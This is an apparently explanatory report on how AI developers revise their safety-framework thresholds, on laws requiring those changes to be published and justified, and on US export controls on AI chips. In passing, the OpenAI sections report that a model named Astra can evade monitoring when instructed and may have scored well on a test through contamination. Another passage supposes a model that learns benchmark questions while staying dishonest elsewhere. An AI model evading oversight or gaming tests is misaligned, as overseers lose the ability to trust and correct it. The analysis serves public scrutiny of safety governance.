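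Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had weaker terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

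On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, which the word "expect" in version 3.1 allowed. On 9 November it had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

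Under the policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and search them for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems, assess its models' alignment, and publish Risk Reports for outside review. The plans don't include a pause. It is unclear which model now counts as "highly capable", because the policy applies that term to individual models and Anthropic based its decision on a trend. The competitor conditions and the minimum requirement for outside review depend on which model counts.

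Critics wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing AI that can improve itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, condemned the company for this in a statement on 18 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage.

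### Who approves a change

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can't block a change to a threshold, although it can reject an outside reviewer. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

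Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It does not have to consult outsiders, give notice or present evidence for a change, although it usually explains its reasons. The policy sets no date for reviewing the thresholds, and if nobody proposes a revision, the existing text stays in force. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

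This arrangement lets the company correct mistakes quickly, as it did when readers found the February wording unclear. It also lets the people a threshold would restrict rewrite it as their models approach it. Version 2.2 and the July redefinition both came shortly before the company had to apply the standard being changed. This timing does not prove bad faith, because a company may discover that a definition is flawed only when it tries to use it. A waiting period before any loosening took effect would give outsiders time to judge whether the change corrected a real flaw.

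### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It had already paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

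The policy does not prescribe any of these steps. It would require some form of delay if Anthropic had a clear lead but lacked a strong safety argument, or if its competitors all had strong safeguards and Anthropic's fell behind theirs. Amodei did not rely on either condition and described the steps as voluntary. The policy allows voluntary steps, and version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks best.

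Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy, which contains neither the six-week delay nor the 14-day wait. The company could shorten or end both without revising the policy or asking its board to approve a change to it.

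## Capability thresholds at other AI companies and the duty to publish changes

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write their own capability thresholds, and both have revised them substantially. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and justify such changes.

### Two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2 (OpenAI, 2025), which still appears to be in force.

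| Part | 2023 version | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Mostly loosening |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical | Little practical effect |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | High-capability models too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Mixed |
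| Testing | Includes a new round whenever effective compute doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Loosening |
| Internal use | Little on models that act against their developers' wishes | Safeguards against such behaviour for some internal uses | Tightening |

OpenAI also redefined the biological threshold. In the 2023 version, a model reached the high level if it helped an expert develop a new kind of weapon. In Version 2, that help counts only toward the critical level, and only if the new weapon is "highly dangerous". A model that helped an expert develop a less dangerous new weapon could now fall below both thresholds.

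OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, citing the old critical level, which covered models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on that scale. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for dropping the lower persuasion levels but a weak case for dropping the critical one.

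The new release rule partly corrects the old one. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) contrasted the new rule with the earlier limit of medium risk. To apply that limit, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions scores low even if a simple jailbreak would make it answer. But the old rule did set a definite limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes version 2 for generally not stating how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

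OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to adopt them. The same leadership appoints the group's members. The board can reverse these decisions.

### How OpenAI applied its critical threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had no such model in 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

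On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after other models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework.

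OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later without publishing a new version of the framework.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, this partial delay fell short of what the framework required. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it did. The framework does not settle whether a model that *may* be critical triggers a full halt.

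OpenAI now monitors all training in which its most capable models use tools. This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as those models use to produce answers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to. The framework doesn't specify what would be an acceptable result for either refusals or evasion, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that the risk was sufficiently low.

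This episode tightened OpenAI's practice in some ways and loosened the apparent meaning of "halt", but the framework's text did not change. In November the company described its safeguards at each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*, another document separate from the framework. Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who applies the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

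### Four versions at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company lists four versions on its *Frontier Safety* page.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Sets levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Aims to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
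| 2.0, February 2025 | Drops autonomy as a separate category, widens biosecurity to other weapons of mass destruction, and adds models that deceive their overseers. Promises "regular" tests instead of fixed intervals |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds another set of capability levels, called TCLs, and a stricter security standard. Merges misalignment with AI research |

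Google has widened the framework's coverage but made some of its terms less definite. It replaced a commitment to test after sixfold growth in compute with a promise of regular tests. Anyone with the compute figures could have checked whether Google kept the earlier commitment, but it is hard to show that a promise of regular tests has been broken. Zhu found that Google also removed a figure for how much AI must accelerate research to cross one threshold.

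Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as Google's most comprehensive approach yet, and the additions support that description. Large internal deployments matter because a model that speeds up AI research can create risks before any customer uses it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement. It also notes that this was the only update without a press release.

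### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and does not protect it comparably. Version 2 requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that this has happened and to meet three further conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
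- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model gave anyone instructions for a weapon, a strict filter on OpenAI's model would mostly inconvenience researchers with legitimate questions, because the attacker would use the rival's model.

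This reasoning applies to misuse but not to models that act on their own. If a rival's model escapes its developer's control, OpenAI's model doesn't become safer to run with weak monitoring. Even for misuse, a second unguarded model may add risk by being cheaper, more reliable or better at one step of an attack than the first.

Several companies could use such clauses in turn. Suppose an unguarded model creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and five rivals then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.1 percentage points. The first company compares its 0.1 points with the existing 1% and decides that the increase isn't meaningful. The fifth compares its 0.1 points with an existing 1.4%, so its increase looks even smaller. Together the five have raised the risk by half, to 1.5%, and no company had to assess the total.

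OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards. But this condition makes the minimum depend on the least careful company. The clause also has no expiry date and doesn't say that OpenAI must restore the old safeguards when the rival fixes its model.

OpenAI does not seem to have invoked the clause by December 2026, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

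Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in version 2.0, saying that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google argued that some measures, such as security against theft, do little for society unless all the leading companies take them. It also said, when announcing that version, that it hoped for common standards (Google DeepMind, 2025). But if each company waits for the others to commit, none has to start. Anthropic's duty to delay now also depends on its competitors.

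These clauses would be safer if an outside body assessed the combined effect of all such changes and if each relaxation expired after a few months unless the company justified it again.

### Benchmark scores as thresholds at xAI

xAI, the developer of Grok, has come closest to stating its thresholds as test scores. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, contained placeholders such as 15% on a virology test and 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. A draft ten days later, also titled *RMF Draft*, kept the virology figure. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and the best language models 35.4%, so Grok would presumably have needed filters or refusals to stay below 15%.

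The finished policy, which xAI (2025) published in August, used different measures. It required Grok to answer fewer than one in twenty "restricted" requests and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. A limit of one in two is also very lenient for a test of lying.

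Numbers like these have an advantage over phrases such as "meaningful uplift", because an outsider can repeat a public test and compare the result with the limit. The limit on restricted requests is harder to check because xAI chooses the requests. Suppose Grok answers 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, and fails. If xAI adds 500 requests that Grok always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and Grok passes without any change to the model.

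A model can also learn a benchmark in training. If MASK's questions enter the training data, Grok may learn to be honest on those questions but remain dishonest elsewhere. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently.

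OpenAI could replace a test without changing its threshold, because the threshold describes an ability. A company whose threshold is a test score would also have to choose a new score. Suppose models that were dishonest 50% of the time on the old test are dishonest 30% of the time on the new one. Keeping the limit at 50% would then loosen the rule. To prevent this, the company could run both tests on the same models and publish the results before it switches.

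xAI (2025) replaced the policy on 31 December with a new framework, in which it promises to review outside standards every year and work them into its benchmarks. xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June that refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yearly updates can keep tests relevant, but each one may also change what a passing score means.

### The legal duty to explain a change

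California, New York and the EU now regulate how companies revise these documents. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act apply the duty to publish changes to "large" frontier developers. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
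|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Material modifications | All updates |
| What the company must provide | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a log of how and why it changed |
| Who receives it, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days of the company confirming the update |
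| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

All three also call for companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. In California, a developer can also face a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

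The American penalties are small for these companies. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a training run large enough to come under SB 53 cost about seventy times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A company might worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

There is no clear public record of a penalty for failing to publish or justify a revision in California or the EU. The best-known complaint was about how to interpret a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. For such models, version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long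 periods.

Version 2 mentions that second condition where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible but not the most natural one. A company that can adopt the narrower reading of an ambiguous duty can loosen the duty without modifying the framework, and so without having to justify a modification.

### Whether explanation restrains loosening

Under a duty to explain changes, a company can no longer quietly delete an inconvenient threshold from its legal framework. Some managers may also abandon changes they would be embarrassed to defend. Outsiders would not see those abandoned changes, so the public record probably understates the duty's effect.

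SB 53 sets no standard for what counts as a good justification for a change, and no official has to approve one. The developer chooses its own thresholds and has up to 30 days after making a change to explain it. Anthropic loosened parts of its policy several times in 2026 and published its reasons, which suggests that companies can still loosen their policies if they are willing to defend the changes publicly.

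A company may also keep more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to justify weakening one of those extra practices if the Frontier Governance Framework stayed the same.

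Rules about what a framework must contain seem to have had more effect. The EU code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's new framework covers all four, although the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the EU published the code, though the timing may be a coincidence. The code doesn't set the level at which manipulation becomes unacceptable, but signatories can't stop assessing that risk, even if they explain why they want to.

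California could strengthen its rule by requiring developers to publish any change that loosens safeguards 30 days before it takes effect, while still letting them tighten safeguards immediately. It could also treat a new interpretation of a threshold or duty as a modification. OpenAI would then have had to justify its reading of the misalignment requirement before relying on it.

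## US export limits on AI chips since 2022

US officials can change export controls on AI chips almost as quickly as a company can change its own safety policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and how it treats applications. Since October 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits, and BIS has responded by adding new measures.

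### How a chip gets its score

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. When the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,800.

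TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. The speed between chips matters for training, because a large run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly share results. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model produces answers, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights. The table gives approximate figures for the main chips, with both speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

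| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800, made for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, made for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, made for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 900 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### Chips built to fit the limits

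In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sales to China of any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 reached both limits. A month later Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and it later slowed the H100's links to make the H800. The slower links alone exempted these versions of Nvidia's best chips from the licence requirement. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

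BIS dropped the test for links in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and packaged them together. These are the limits for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density at which controls apply |
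|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its area was 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into 740 square millimetres, the chip would have needed a licence. Nvidia also made a slightly slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, because the original had a TPP a little over the threshold of 4,800.

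The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power but more memory bandwidth, so it was weak for training but good for running models. Running models became more important once developers began to use long reasoning to improve answers.

In April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia made the requirement public when it told investors to expect a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Within four months, the government had blocked H20 sales to China and then allowed them under licence, without changing the published limits.

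### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought the chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained largely unable to buy them. Most other countries would each have had a basic cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200 chips.

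Small orders did not count toward the cap, but an exporter using that exemption had to notify BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H200s), as a summary on JD Supra explains. The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

Critics attacked the rule's reach and its likely effect. It classified companies by the home country of their ultimate parent, and the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the Swedish carmaker Volvo would count as Chinese because its majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that countries such as Malaysia, which had planned to become major data-centre hubs, might turn to Chinese technology instead.

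Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the worldwide limits never had any effect. But BIS did not remove the text until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance.

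### January 2026: the same threshold, a weaker duty

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS added the policy to its regulations on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed licence applications for these chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

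The older TPP threshold of 4,800 still determines whether a chip needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) amended the rules for licence applications and reviews but did not change the control list. An H200 scores more than three times the licensing threshold, so Nvidia still has to apply, but it now has a realistic chance of approval. This was the largest loosening of the chip controls since 2022, and it does not show up in the control list's TPP limits.

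BIS does not explain why it chose 21,000. The figure is 1% above the MI325X's score, and BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer B200 is above both limits and still faces a presumption of denial.

To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
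- Total shipments of that product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of its shipments to US customers.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance.

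The first two conditions make it much harder to sell China a chip designed to fall below the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. Half of a B200 would score about 18,000 and have about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which is below both limits. But a company that made such a chip only for China would have no American sales, and because exports are capped at half of American sales, it could not export any.

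The 50% cap is a threshold that rises with shipments to American customers. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may ship up to 500,000 to China. Shipping another 200,000 to American customers would allow it to ship 100,000 more to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales don't use up Nvidia's share. The cap keeps China's supply of a given chip below America's, but it does not limit the total computing power China receives.

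Testing by an outside laboratory provides unusually strong evidence for an AI rule, since most other AI rules rely on what developers report about themselves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It can confirm a chip's capabilities, but not how the buyer later uses the chip.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Alibaba might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse it one for the same chips in Malaysia.

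### Licences and deliveries

Export licence data are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so the first came before the regulations included the new policy.

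EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the approved buyers. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and to two other companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of having Chinese military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

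If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion. That is almost 18 times the basic three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Malaysia.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The "very small quantity" he described included exports to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

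The delay was partly due to Beijing, which had blocked imports and loosened the block only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 per supplier in the May records. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, EconoTimes reported. There is no clear public total for deliveries.

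The January change was significant even though few chips were delivered. BIS had given up most of its control over how many could be sold, and for much of the year the Chinese government's import policy limited sales more than the American rule did.

### Rented chips and the limit of 12 million

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Both opinions came long before large language models, and cloud computing gradually turned this reading of "export" into a large gap in the chip controls.

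The gap was already known when the Diffusion Rule came out, and guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* were worried about Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives two later examples. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider.

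BIS issued guidance in mid-2026 on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but lawyers considered it a clarification of existing limits, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). In August, US officials began to study how much remote access to Nvidia chips Chinese companies were renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to such rentals.

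The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. A data centre would exceed the limit by providing 758 H200s, which score 15,832 each, or 334 B200s.

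At full speed, 758 H200s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the amount at which the EU's stricter duties begin. A real training run might take more than twice as long. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s, would be 2.7 times the limit, and INF Tech's Blackwell chips would be about seven times the limit if they were B200s. The limit therefore allows research and modest commercial use but rules out the largest training runs. Like any fixed compute threshold, it will weaken as algorithms improve unless BIS lowers it.

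BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Suppose a provider gives a Chinese customer 500 H200s at one site and 400 at another. The sites provide about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, so neither needs a licence if they operate separately. If the provider links them, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the provider needs a licence.

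A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers, since the limit applies to data centres rather than to customers. But if it connected those chips to train one model, the sites might count as linked. Renting chips in small batches would be more useful for running finished models, which needs less communication between sites than training does. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adapt by training models at home and running them abroad.

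The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops. It promised to review licence applications case by case.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. The firm also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that is right, evasion has weakened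 the controls far more than licensed sales in 2026 have.

### Rules that take effect at once

A US agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these requirements. BIS published the January rule as final, and it took effect the same day. The November rule also took effect on publication, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the limit of 12 million or the way it counts linked sites.

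BIS can move even faster by writing to a company directly, as the H20 case showed. Under a case-by-case policy, officials can also loosen or tighten the controls by approving or refusing more applications. The public would not normally find out about such a change, and did in November only because a committee chairman chose to publish the records. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

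The exemption from public comment makes sense when BIS tightens a limit, because if BIS announced a restriction six months ahead, Chinese companies would buy the chips before it took effect. That reason does not apply when BIS loosens a limit, since nobody hurries to buy before a ban ends. A comment period on the January rule would have delayed some sales and given critics a chance to ask for evidence. BIS estimated that the rule would add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of work, but it published no estimate of how much computing power China would gain.

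A fast procedure has not always led to fast decisions. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 in about a month, but BIS took a year to cover that chip. The H20 was on the market for more than a year before the government restricted it. Cloud access remained open for almost two years after the Diffusion Rule raised the issue. BIS could have acted within days in each case, so the delay came from the time officials took to notice the problem and agree on a response.

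The power to change the limits also seems to have moved from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to other parts of the government. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has the engineers and the licensing records, so a rule written by other offices may reflect the president's priorities more closely and the technical evidence less so.

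### Selling or restricting

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep using American chips and software. They argue that if Nvidia can't sell to these developers, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese firms, which can spend the revenue on catching up. They also point out that the H200 is a generation behind the best American chips, and that Nvidia can invest the revenue from sales in its next chips. Kessler defended the January policy by saying that export controls should evolve with technology.

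Opponents point to the number of chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* describes an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of the effect of selling China 850,000 H200s, slightly fewer than the 879,000 BIS later approved. China was expected to make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the imports would have roughly tripled its new supply. The think tank concluded that this many chips could train models as good as the leading American ones.

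The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself made a strong argument for restriction in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that large amounts of computing power could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It treats anything over 758 H200s as a significant amount for a data centre that rents chips to Chinese companies. The January policy had allowed BIS to approve 75,000 chips for a single Chinese buyer, about a hundred times as many. Both rules call for case-by-case review, so they do not formally contradict each other, but it is hard to see what view of the danger would justify both numbers.

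The argument for selling American AI chips to China depends on China's willingness to keep relying on them. Beijing's import block suggests that it isn't willing, and James reported that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market. Supporters can reply that the American restrictions of 2022 drove China to this, which may be true, but reopening sales now would not necessarily undo it.

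The United States can also end Chinese access to rented chips more easily than access to chips sold to China. A provider can cut off a rented chip immediately. A president can restore the presumption of denial in a day, but the chips already in China will keep working for years. Officials who are unsure how dangerous Chinese access is should therefore prefer rental to sale, with a record of who uses the chips and for what. The January policy instead made it easier to install chips in China than in a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere.

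### Attempts to fix the limits in law

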